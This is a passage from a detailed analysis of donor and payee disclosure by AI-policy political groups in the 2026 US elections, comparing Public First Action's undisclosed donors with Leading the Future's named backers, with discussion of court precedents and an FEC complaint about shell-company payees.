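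The movement's charitable giving is often public too. Manifund, a funding platform, runs a database of AI safety grants, compiled from public sources, that lists gifts as small as $7,500 from named individuals. The database is better evidence of a habit of openness than the forum posts, since donors to a charity don't usually have to reveal themselves.

The inference from there to the unnamed donors is weak. Transformer knew of six people who had given directly to the super PACs. People who give openly are presumably more comfortable with publicity than those who don't, so these six may not resemble the nonprofit's other donors at all. Those donors could include people with no connection to effective altruism, who wouldn't be expected to follow its norms. Even people in the community might value frank argument about ideas without thinking that everyone should publish their political gifts.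 Cohen, the largest individual donor known at the time, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

The claim might still persuade some of the donors. Anyone who gave to Public First Action and believes in radical openness can announce the gift. But the claim wouldn't apply to donors who don't share that belief. The argument that voters ought to know who is paying to influence them doesn't depend on what the donors believe, so it applies equally to a donor who has always been secretive.

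### Transformer's own funders

Transformer is close to the movement it was criticising. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds fellowships and grants for reporters who cover AI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic organisation that has long supported work on AI risk. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is on Tarbell's leadership team and used to head communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Transformer also says it believes that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, and that such technology could pose serious risks.

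Tarbell publishes its donor list. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry, names 11 funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* has the amounts for many of the gifts:

| Funder | Given to Tarbell, 2022–26 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
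| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | 1% |
| All recorded funders | $26.0 million | 100% |

Each list leaves out donors that the other includes, but both show that Tarbell gets nearly all its money from donors who also fund AI safety work. Public First Action is not on either list.

Critics have used these connections against both organisations. In early 2026 Transformer investigated the Digital First Project, a technology policy group run by Nathan Leamer, who also heads Leading the Future's advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI. Leamer responded that Transformer's staff had worked for, and taken money from, organisations on an "ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* printed his statement next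 to a link to Transformer's full list of donors. Transformer asked Leamer for the donors to Digital First, its parent organisation and Build American AI, but he didn't provide them.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a similar criticism of Tarbell's fellowships, which pay the salaries of reporters at outlets such as NBC. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the fellows and their newsrooms had "complete autonomy" and that Tarbell kept strict editorial independence from its donors. In September 2026, the same newspaper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that publicise AI's possible harms.

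If this funding had biased Transformer, it would most likely have made the publication gentler on a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Transformer instead accused Public First Action of operating as a dark money vehicle. Around the start of July, it published another critical report, which found that the group had paid for advertising in a Colorado congressional primary through Latino Victory Fund, and that neither organisation had told voters before the election. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* criticises the other side for similar reasons. This coverage is decent evidence that Transformer's funders don't control what it publishes, though not proof that it is neutral. A publication that sympathises with a movement may criticise it in the hope of improving it, and the headline of Transformer's April article reads more like advice to AI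 safety groups than an attack on them.

Some of the unnamed donors might also give money to Tarbell. That wouldn't be very surprising, because AI safety has fairly few large donors, but there is no evidence of it and outsiders can't check. If there were an overlap, Transformer would have been arguing, perhaps unknowingly, against the wishes of people who help fund it.

Readers can check the central facts without relying on Transformer, because the transfers are in FEC filings and Anthropic has since published the restriction on its gifts. A few details rest on Transformer's reporting, including Cohen's remarks and the group's refusal to discuss its donors, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Other people who study AI politics also use Transformer's data. For example, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, took its figures for the 2026 elections from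 Transformer's campaign finance tracker.

Transformer's funding could reasonably affect how much readers trust its choice of stories, its tone and its description of what effective altruists believe. But the argument that voters should know who pays for election advertising would be just as strong or weak if Leamer had made it.

Transformer's openness about its own money matters to the charge of inconsistency, because Public First Action could have made the same charge in return if Tarbell had kept its funders secret. Tarbell names them even though, by Transformer's reasoning, an organisation that isn't paying for election advertising has much less need to do so.

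## The case for leaving the donors unnamed

### What the group and its donors replied

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer in April, following its general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, instead talked about opponents trying to buy the election.

Michael Cohen, then the largest individual donor on the public record, came closer to defending the arrangement when he said that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". Transformer also asked why he had given to a super PAC and not to the nonprofit. He did not directly address this, but said he was worried about the AI industry's political spending, particularly Leading the Future's, and wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can". A reader commenting on the article agreed with Transformer and had other complaints about the group's strategy, such as its support for pro-Trump Republicans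 with no real commitment to AI safety.

A fuller defence from Brad Carson, Chris Stewart or any other donor is hard to find. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Carson said in July that the group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but it gives no names or amounts.

It can make sense for a group to refuse to discuss any of its donors, because once it confirms some names, people can draw conclusions from its silence about others. But that doesn't explain why Public First Action keeps the names private. Its supporters' remarks suggest two reasons: the practice is normal, and the other side is spending heavily. A third argument, based on donor privacy, is much more developed, but it comes from judges and advocates who were not writing about Public First Action, and the group may not agree with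 it.

### Donor privacy and the courts

Lauer (2025), in *‘Dark money’ is not the boogeyman it’s made out to be*, makes the general case for privacy. Lauer runs the People United for Privacy Foundation, which defends anonymous giving, and argues that people should be able to take part in politics without risking their jobs or facing harassment at home. Some of America's founders wrote under pen names, and abolitionists and civil rights campaigners relied on private donors. Lauer also argues that forcing nonprofits to name their donors would not reduce the number of attack ads, since most come from groups that already disclose their donors, but it might silence nonprofits that would rather stay out of elections than expose their supporters.

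The main legal precedent is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a state court fined the group $100,000 for refusing to name its ordinary members. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The justices reasoned that forcing a group to reveal its members can restrict freedom of association as effectively as more direct methods.

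In 2021 the court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California had required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential, but it had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them online, and it rarely used them to start fraud investigations. The justices voted six to three to strike down the rule for every charity, including those whose donors faced no particular threat. This strengthens the case for privacy considerably, because donors don't always have to prove that someone is targeting them.

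Neither case was about election spending, though, and *Bonta* left in place the eight-to-one ruling in *Citizens United* that upheld disclosure. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) did allow a minor party to keep its donors private if it showed a "reasonable probability" of threats, harassment or reprisals, and in 1982 the court exempted the Socialist Workers Party in Ohio on those grounds. Someone had fired shots at one of the party's offices, and members had lost their jobs. The group Citizens United, by contrast, had been naming donors for years and could not point to any retaliation.

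All these cases concern what the government may force a group to reveal. Transformer was asking Public First Action to name its donors voluntarily, which no constitutional right prevents. But the rulings rest on the concern that publicity can hurt people and discourage them from supporting a cause, and that concern applies to voluntary disclosure too. If the group told donors it would keep their names private, publishing them now without permission would also be a breach of trust. Neither consideration would stop the group from setting different terms for future gifts.

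Lauer also argues that the problem is small. In 2024, nonprofits that don't name their donors spent about $62 million directly on federal campaigns and gave about $1 billion to super PACs and similar groups. Together, that is less than 7 per cent of the roughly $16 billion spent by everyone, or about 12 per cent using Massoglia's later count. But unnamed donors probably supplied more than 80 per cent of the outside money that reached the Public First network's super PACs by the end of September. Lauer adds that money can't make voters agree with a message, and notes that Kamala Harris lost despite having more dark money behind her than Donald Trump. That is true, but Public First Action presumably thinks advertising makes some difference, since it is spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

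### Who might retaliate

Some political donors have faced retaliation. Justice Clarence Thomas, who cast the lone vote against disclosure in *Citizens United*, pointed to California's 2008 referendum on banning same-sex marriage. Opponents of the ban had used public records to map the homes and businesses of people who donated to support it, and some of those donors reported vandalism and death threats. Thomas thought the disclosure exemptions for threatened groups offered little protection, since a donor may not know about the danger until their name is already public. In the technology industry's best-known case, Brendan Eich, who had given $1,000 to the campaign for the ban, became chief executive of Mozilla in March 2014 and resigned within two weeks amid protests over the gift.

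A public backlash of that kind seems unlikely against people who fund AI safeguards, because most voters support safeguards. Carson himself called voters "firmly pro-safeguards" in June, according to Axios. Donors have more reason to worry about employers and government officials.

People concerned about AI risk had discussed that worry before Transformer's article. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passes on reports that people had ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with public donations of less than $10. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, published on LessWrong in October 2025, estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made it about 20 per cent harder to become a civil servant under the Trump administration. The estimate comes from a technical researcher who had consulted about seven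 policy specialists. The post also includes a story about someone who missed out on a fairly important political appointment because of an old $25 gift to Hillary Clinton.

When a reader asked how to support political work without creating a public record, another replied that gifts to a 501(c)(4) could stay private, and called this a "decent but not perfect option". The exchange shows that someone could prefer giving through a nonprofit for reasons unrelated to deceiving voters. It was not about Public First Action, though, and nobody knows whether any of the group's donors read it.

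The evidence for these career costs is fairly thin. Most of it is second-hand, and the 20 per cent figure is one person's guess. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) also suggested that officials did not check donations systematically, that donation history mattered little for technical posts, and that screening civil servants this way was illegal. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that for almost everyone the benefits of a large donation strongly outweighed the personal costs. The post's author knew of nobody whose donations had affected their ability to run an organisation outside government, which suggests that the post overlooked Eich.

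Giving through a bipartisan super PAC would not entirely solve the career problem. A suspicious official could easily work out that about 93 per cent of the money Public First PAC had passed on by the end of September went to its Democratic sister committee, so a donor to the PAC might not look neutral.

The strongest case for privacy may be that of the OpenAI employees Carson mentioned, who were funding a group whose main opponent gets much of its money from their company's president. A super PAC must report a donor's employer, occupation and mailing address, as Calcagno (2024) explains in *Constitutional Validity of Public Donor Disclosure Requirements for Dark Money Organizations*, so journalists can sort donors by company. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* compiles 162 political gifts from Google employees and ranks the largest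 donors. An engineer who didn't want to argue about politics with colleagues or managers might reasonably prefer to stay off such a list.

Yet several people in that position gave openly. Axios found that AI company employees, including some from Google and OpenAI, gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC between April and June. Most of them worked at Anthropic, where supporting AI regulation is unlikely to upset their employer, so their donations are weak evidence about the risks elsewhere. Donations to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC, are better evidence. It spent more than $1.7 million supporting Alex Bores, the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to defeat, and Wieder reports in *'I got crushed'* that one of its two biggest backers worked on AI safety at OpenAI. No retaliation against these donors is publicly known. This makes secrecy for every donor harder to justify, though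 others may still have reason to fear retaliation, since the people with the most to lose are the least likely to give openly.

### Standard practice

Cohen was right that the arrangement is common. As early as 2012, the nonprofit American Action Network spent nearly $12 million on elections alongside an allied super PAC, the Congressional Leadership Fund, according to Calcagno. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, told Wieder that dark money "has become very normalized now". *Dark money network spending more than ever in 2026 cycle*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, describes a single network of 13 nonprofits that had given more than $33.1 million to 31 super PACs. Public First Action's $24.3 million is almost three-quarters of that, which is a lot for one nonprofit but not extraordinary in American politics.

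This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Public First Action invented the practice. It also suggests that donors had no reason to be suspicious of giving to the nonprofit. But it doesn't justify the practice. Glavin was only describing a trend, and CREW published its figures to criticise the practice.

The network also relies on unnamed donors more than the word "standard" suggests. Petry uses the 2026 Senate race in Texas as an example of how easily donors can hide. In that race, groups that don't name their donors supplied 36 per cent of the $49.4 million behind the candidates' main super PACs. The share in the Public First network was more than twice as high.

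A better version of Cohen's defence is about fairness. A group that gives up a legal advantage while its competitors keep it may lose without making politics any more open. How much this excuses Public First Action depends on how much money it would lose by naming its donors and whether its opponents are hiding theirs. Leading the Future's biggest funders, at least, are on the public record.

### Outspent by the other side

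One argument for leaving the donors unnamed is that their money helps counter Leading the Future, which has far more. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million, while the three super PACs in the Public First network had about $2.1 million between them, according to filings reported by Axios. Politicians who see only Leading the Future's money might decide that supporting AI regulation is too politically risky. If some donors will give only anonymously, requiring their names would leave those politicians with less protection.

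danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a blog post from before Transformer's article, explains why a counterweight could matter so much. When voters are on one side of an issue and all the big donors are on the other, candidates face a difficult choice. With large donors on both sides, they can simply side with the voters, and on AI safeguards the voters mostly agree with Public First Action.

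This reasoning also suggests that the network doesn't need to match its rival dollar for dollar. Transformer reported that Carson had always conceded having a fraction of Leading the Future's money, but said the group needed less because the public was on its side. If so, losing some donors would hurt it less. danieleth also saw early signs that Leading the Future's money was becoming "a little toxic" for the candidates it supported. That could happen only because people knew where the money came from. It is awkward for the network to benefit from publicity about its rival's donors while keeping its own secret.

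The two networks were closer in spending than in bank balances. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries and the Public First network about $20 million, according to CNBC. In the New York race that mattered most to both, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost even though the other side spent at least $13 million supporting him, going by Sledge's total for the race. Most of that $13 million must have come from unnamed donors. In that race, the anonymous money went beyond the counterweight role claimed for it, letting a network that would otherwise have had less to spend than its rival spend far more.

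The threat also shrank as the year went on. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and that the largest network had spent only modestly on the general election. Public First Action could not have known this in the spring, when it was planning for a rival with far more money, but by the autumn the emergency was a weaker reason for keeping donors' names from voters.

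Nobody outside the group knows how many donors would leave if it named them. If the nonprofit had lost half of the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs, the PACs would still have had about $17.5 million from outside the network. That would have been a serious loss, but the counterweight would have survived. If almost all the donors would have left, the loss would have been much worse, though voters might then wonder why so few of the group's supporters were willing to back it publicly.

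Leading the Future's supporters could also argue that a good cause justifies hiding their donors, since they think heavy regulation would hold back a valuable technology. Anyone who accepts this argument for one network has to accept it for both, or explain why voters should get less information about the side that is right.

### What the group could publish instead

Public First Action has choices between complete silence and publishing its whole donor list. The options below could also be combined.

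| Option | What voters would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people funding election work to give directly to a super PAC | The name, employer and amount for each donor above $200 | Some donors would give less or nothing |
| Name the nonprofit's large donors | Who provides most of the money, though not what each gift paid for | Exposes some people who wanted to fund only education or lobbying |
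| Publish donor categories with totals | Which industries and interests pay, and how much depends on a few people | Voters must trust the group's figures |

Direct giving would be the simplest, because Public First PAC already takes money from individuals. The nonprofit could keep accepting anonymous gifts for education and lobbying while promising not to pass any of them to super PACs. Direct giving would also ease the nonprofit's tax problem, because money that goes straight from a donor to a super PAC doesn't count toward its limit on election spending. If the full $24.3 million counts as election work, the nonprofit needs roughly $25 million of other spending to stay within a 49 per cent limit. However, it could no longer move its general funds into a close race at the last minute.

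Naming only large donors would protect most of the people with the career worries described on LessWrong. It would take more than 2,400 gifts of $10,000 to make up $24.3 million, so much of the money probably came in larger amounts. Seven of the network's 16 named donors had each given at least $250,000 by the end of September, and together those seven accounted for more than 90 per cent of the money. If the nonprofit's donors are similar, voters could learn most of what they want to know from a short list. The group could also follow the courts' approach to exemptions and leave out anyone who could show a serious risk of retaliation.

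Disclosing only donor categories would reveal the least, but categories can mean little without amounts. For example, a $50 donation from one OpenAI engineer would make part of Carson's remark to CNBC true. A useful disclosure would show how much of the election money came from AI company employees, from investors and from the ten largest donors, and an outside accountant would check the totals. The group would have to keep the categories broad, because "founder of an AI company, $5 million" might identify the donor as surely as a name.

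The group could do all of this without breaking a promise to past donors. It could ask them for permission, name those who agree, and publish the total given by those who refuse.

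## Whether Leading the Future is more open

Transformer thought Public First Action's secrecy looked worse when compared with its main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, which it wrote "fully discloses all of its donors". The fairness defence of Public First Action is much weaker if its rival raised more money while naming its donors.

### Two networks with a similar shape

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. It buys no candidate advertising itself but, like Public First Action, funds affiliates that do: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Koltai found that it had given each of them $20 million of the about $52 million it had paid out. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) gives a higher figure for that committee, $24.5 million by 14 October. Leading the Future also gave $3 million to a state committee, American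 Mission Florida. Late in the campaign, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm is Build American AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the network | A super PAC, which must name its donors | A 501(c)(4), which generally need not |
| Who gives to the super PACs | Andreessen Horowitz's founders ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) and three smaller donors | Mostly unnamed donors, through the nonprofit, plus 16 named people |
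| Super PAC income traceable to a named person or company, to 30 September | Nearly all | About 15 per cent |
| Whom the super PACs pay | Mainly two companies formed in October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, an advertising firm, in the case of Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| What the nonprofit does | Issue advertising, including paid influencers | Issue advertising, education, lobbying and gifts to super PACs |

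Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* criticises this network too for passing money through layers that obscure its original source. A voter who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future and needs a second search to find the Brockmans, but a voter who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC can't trace the money past Public First Action.

### The named donors, with some qualifications

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* for 2025 lists $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from Perplex AI Inc. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in February 2026, bringing the total to $75.1 million. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and American Mission received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software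 firm Palantir. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz therefore supplied about 99 per cent of the money, either directly or through the Andreessen Horowitz company.

Many accounts, including Koltai's, put the total at $125 million. The Campaign Legal Center reached that figure by listing $50 million from the investment firm and $25 million from each of its two founders. But the FEC report shows the founders' gifts as their shares of the firm's gift, so adding them counts the same $50 million twice.

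In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. By then, its super PACs had reported about $76 million from outside donors. The rest could be gifts to Build American AI, unpaid pledges, or both. Outsiders can confirm only a little over half of that total, as with Public First Action's $80 million.

Building the Future is a more serious exception. It spent $2.51 million, about 7 per cent of the network's independent expenditures, supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no donors for the committee on 1 December, because its fundraising figures stopped at 30 September. Citation Needed says the committee draws on the network's usual backers, which is probably right, but the committee started advertising only in mid-October, so South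 Carolina's voters had little chance to check this before they voted. The donors' names should appear in a later report.

Transformer raised two further qualifications in April. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms even though he is one of the largest donors. The $100,000 from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity, is connected to Perplexity, an AI company that is barred from funding federal elections because it holds a government contract.

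Neither of these hides much from voters. The FEC report lists OpenAI as Brockman's employer, and most people could guess who is behind Perplex AI. It is unclear whether Brockman's money represents OpenAI's interests, and there is a similar doubt about the Anthropic staff who gave to Public First PAC, but voters can at least argue about donors' motives when they know who the donors are.

OpenAI's staff argued about Brockman's donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told them in the autumn he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) attributes his decision to a backlash among employees. It also reports that Conway's spokesman, Jay Carney, said Conway regretted giving to the operation at all. Leading the Future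 received no new donations between July and September.

Supporters of disclosure can say that it worked in this case, since people affected by a powerful man's political spending found out about it and objected. Defenders of privacy can say that publicity cost the network up to $25 million, and that Public First Action's donors might back out under similar pressure. The episode does suggest that naming donors can be expensive. But Leading the Future bore that cost and still had more than $20 million in hand in mid-October, so fairness does not seem to entitle its opponent to avoid the same risk.

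Leading the Future doesn't deserve much moral credit for its openness, though. It follows the rules for super PACs, and its strategy probably benefits from publicity. Sledge describes a model borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry: amass a huge fund to punish candidates who support regulation and reward those who don't. The fund can only frighten politicians who know about it. Still, the backers chose a form that exposed their names when they could have given everything to a nonprofit.

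### Build American AI

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors. Transformer says that Leading the Future funds it and that it "almost certainly" has other donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported the nonprofit's launch in October 2025. It was set up to run issue ads for federal AI rules in place of state ones, and a person familiar with the plans expected it to spend at least $10 million by the spring.

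The money that Leading the Future gives to Build American AI comes from named donors. Build American AI's other donors are as hidden as Public First Action's, but there is no sign that their money reaches candidates through the super PACs, because Build American AI does not appear among the contributors to Leading the Future, Think Big or American Mission. That is the main difference between the two nonprofits. They are about equally secretive as issue advertisers, though Build American AI may have been less open with its audience.

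In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency called SM4 was recruiting social media influencers for Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reprints long excerpts from her article. SM4 had invited Lorenz to take part, and other creators confirmed similar offers, such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain why beating China was important. The suggested lines included "I'm Team USA!!!" and a worry that China could get personal data "from me and my kids."

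The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. A briefing document described plans to add political commentators, business leaders and men's lifestyle accounts. Two mothers with popular Instagram accounts, one with 412,000 followers, posted videos about the importance of building AI in America. Both labelled the videos as advertisements, but neither said who paid for them.

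The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry's AI agenda, and its headline is harsher than the evidence it reprints. The quoted messages mention no candidate, so by Transformer's own reasoning the public has less need to know who funded them. But a super PAC's television advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, which at least tells viewers that it is political. The posts, including one in which a mother explains how AI keeps her organised, omitted the donors' names and gave viewers no such notice.

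### Was Public First Action still the only one?

Transformer compared Public First Action with two other nonprofits, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, and wrote that Public First Action was "so far" the only one channelling money into super PACs. Innovation Council Action launched at the end of March 2026 with a claimed $100 million. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, endorsed it.

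Almost three months later, Transformer found no federal spending by the group, no gifts to any federal PAC, and no advertising on Meta or Google. On 29 April one of its directors filed papers to dissolve the nonprofit and revoked them 11 minutes later. The next day he closed Innovation Council PAC, a committee formed in October 2025 that listed the same website. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had noticed in April that this PAC reported no money. A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action said that earlier reporting on its spending and structure was still accurate, and that its plans had never involved the PAC.

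The check on Innovation Council Action covers only the period to mid-June, though no later gift from it to a super PAC has come to light. Build American AI isn't on the donor lists, which run into the autumn. Transformer's statement was therefore probably still true in November for the nonprofits it named. Extending the statement to every AI group would be riskier, because new super PACs kept appearing, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together on the safety side, and nonprofits may have given to some of them.

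Public First Action itself was probably doing more of this by then. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin reported that "Public First" had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long worked on AI safety. They did not say which part of the network paid. Public First PAC had only about $500,000 left at the end of September, so the nonprofit is the most likely source. The arrangement is apparently not standard among the main AI groups that Transformer compared, though it may be in American politics generally.

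### The complaint about hidden payees

A super PAC must disclose the recipients of its spending as well as its donors. Leading the Future looks much worse on this point. On 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had illegally concealed the real recipients of more than $10.5 million.

Each super PAC had sent nearly all its money to one company:

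| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending in the complaint | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
| Company paid | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Amount paid to it | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
| Share of spending | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Company's address | A mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | A mail centre in Reno, Nevada |

(The complaint gives American Mission's share as 94.4 per cent, but that leaves out about $30,000 of overheads.)

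Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and neither had a website. The Campaign Legal Center found no other clients for Lantern, and the only other client it found for Summit Ridge was the network's own Florida committee. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them. Think Big's payments to Lantern covered television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages, research, management consulting and about $600,000 of polling. The reports do not show which pollster carried out the polls.

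A committee must give the date, amount and purpose of each payment it itemises, but it doesn't usually have to list its contractors' subcontractors. The FEC said so in 1983 in advice to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, but it relied on specific facts about the campaign's media firm. The firm was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

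The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test. It says the two companies appeared at about the same time as the super PACs, serve nobody outside the network and supposedly do the work of half a dozen specialist firms, and it concludes that they are "payment clearinghouses". If so, the super PACs should have reported the firms that did the work.

It cites several cases in which the FEC took a similar view. In one, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid for automated phone calls through his media firm to keep the company that made the calls out of his reports, because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its contractors to pass money to an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, in return for his support.

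The evidence in those cases was stronger, because Jenkins admitted what he had done and the head of Bachmann's contractor held a post in the campaign. The evidence here is circumstantial. The Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that public records don't show whether either company has its own officers or employees, and it infers the network's involvement from the matching dates, mail centres and client lists. That seems enough to justify an investigation, which is all the complaint must show at this stage, but it doesn't prove a violation.

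The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee must report a subcontractor only when the company in between is merely a conduit. On that view, Lantern and Summit Ridge's subcontractors might not have to be reported if the two companies did some real work, such as hiring and supervising them. The Campaign Legal Center calls this reading legally flawed and has challenged the dismissal in court.

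*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they complied with campaign finance law. Leading the Future also told WIRED that its tactics were legal, but it has not publicly explained why it needed the two companies. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation, or may fear losing clients in one party if they are seen helping the other. Both explanations are plausible, but they are a critic's guesses.

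The payments continued, and by late October American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Think Big's payments to Lantern still made up more than 90 per cent of its spending. The Tech Oversight Project alleges that Leading the Future pays its own consultants in a similar way, through a company called Prusik Partners.

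The FEC had taken no known action on the complaint by early December. It needs four members to enforce the law and had only two before the election (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). A Senate panel held a hearing on 17 November for nominees who could restore the quorum (Greenwood, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*, 2026), and the Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Even if the new members take up the case quickly, any ruling will come too late for voters in 2026.

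### Donors and payees compared

Leading the Future is far more open about its donors than Public First Action. Transformer's comparison was right in April and was still mostly right in November, with Building the Future as the main exception.

The Public First network's super PACs appear to be more open about whom they pay, though the evidence is thinner. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which did most of the network's spending, reports payments to Bryson Gillette, a firm that anyone can look up. That firm may use subcontractors whom the PAC doesn't list, as the FEC's 1983 advice allows. The advantage doesn't extend to the nonprofits, since neither Public First Action nor Build American AI has to publish a full list of whom it pays. Public First Action, too, has put another organisation between itself and the public, by using Latino Victory Fund to pay for advertising in Colorado.

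For most voters, a super PAC's donors matter more than the firms it pays. Knowing that an AI investor paid for an attack on Alex Bores might change how someone judges it, but the name of the firm that sent the text messages probably wouldn't. Payees matter more to regulators and reporters, who use them to check whether a super PAC shares consultants with a candidate's campaign and might be illegally coordinating with it. If the Campaign Legal Center is right, Leading the Future's super PACs broke the law by concealing payees, though few voters would have used that information. Public First Action may have legally withheld the names of donors that many voters would want to know.

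## Whether the transfers raise legal problems

Transformer did not accuse Public First Action of breaking any law. Its April article raises legal doubts only about others. A watchdog worried that the super PAC Dream NYC was too close to Alex Bores's campaign, and Perplexity gave to Leading the Future through a separate company.

No complaint against the Public First network is publicly known either. One could exist, since the FEC keeps open cases confidential, but people who file complaints usually announce them. The Campaign Legal Center announced its complaint against Leading the Future's super PACs in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*.

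Four rules could apply to money that moves from a nonprofit to a super PAC. Whether anyone broke them depends on facts the public can't see, such as a donor's instructions or the nonprofit's total spending. Outsiders would need those facts to write a complaint, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the network complied.

### Giving in another person's name

Federal law forbids making a contribution in another person's name, knowingly letting someone use your name for such a contribution, or knowingly accepting one. The FEC's regulations give the example of a contributor who gives money that someone else provided and doesn't tell the recipient who provided it.

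Read literally, this could cover every gift from a nonprofit to a super PAC, because nonprofits nearly always get their money from others. In practice, the FEC looks at the arrangement between the parties to decide who really made the contribution. If a donor gives a nonprofit $1 million and tells it to send the money to a super PAC, the donor is the real contributor. The nonprofit is the real contributor if the donor lets it decide how to use the money, even if the donor could guess where some of it would go.

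A complaint would therefore have to show an instruction or an understanding between donor and nonprofit. These rarely appear in documents that outsiders can read, so investigators begin with circumstantial signs. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* in MUR ("matter under review") 8110 lists several: the group gave soon after it was formed or received the money, it had done little beforehand, and the gift was large compared with its other spending.

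### What happened in MUR 8110

In this case, an unknown donor had given $5 million to a new 501(c)(4), American Coalition for Conservative Policies, by 14 July 2020. The coalition sent $3.1 million to a second nonprofit, Policies, Solutions, and Action for America, and $1.8 million to a third, RightOn Issues. Within three days, the second nonprofit gave $1 million to a super PAC working on Georgia's Senate elections. It later gave the same super PAC $475,000 and sent $1.5 million to RightOn Issues, which gave $1.32 million to three super PACs in September.

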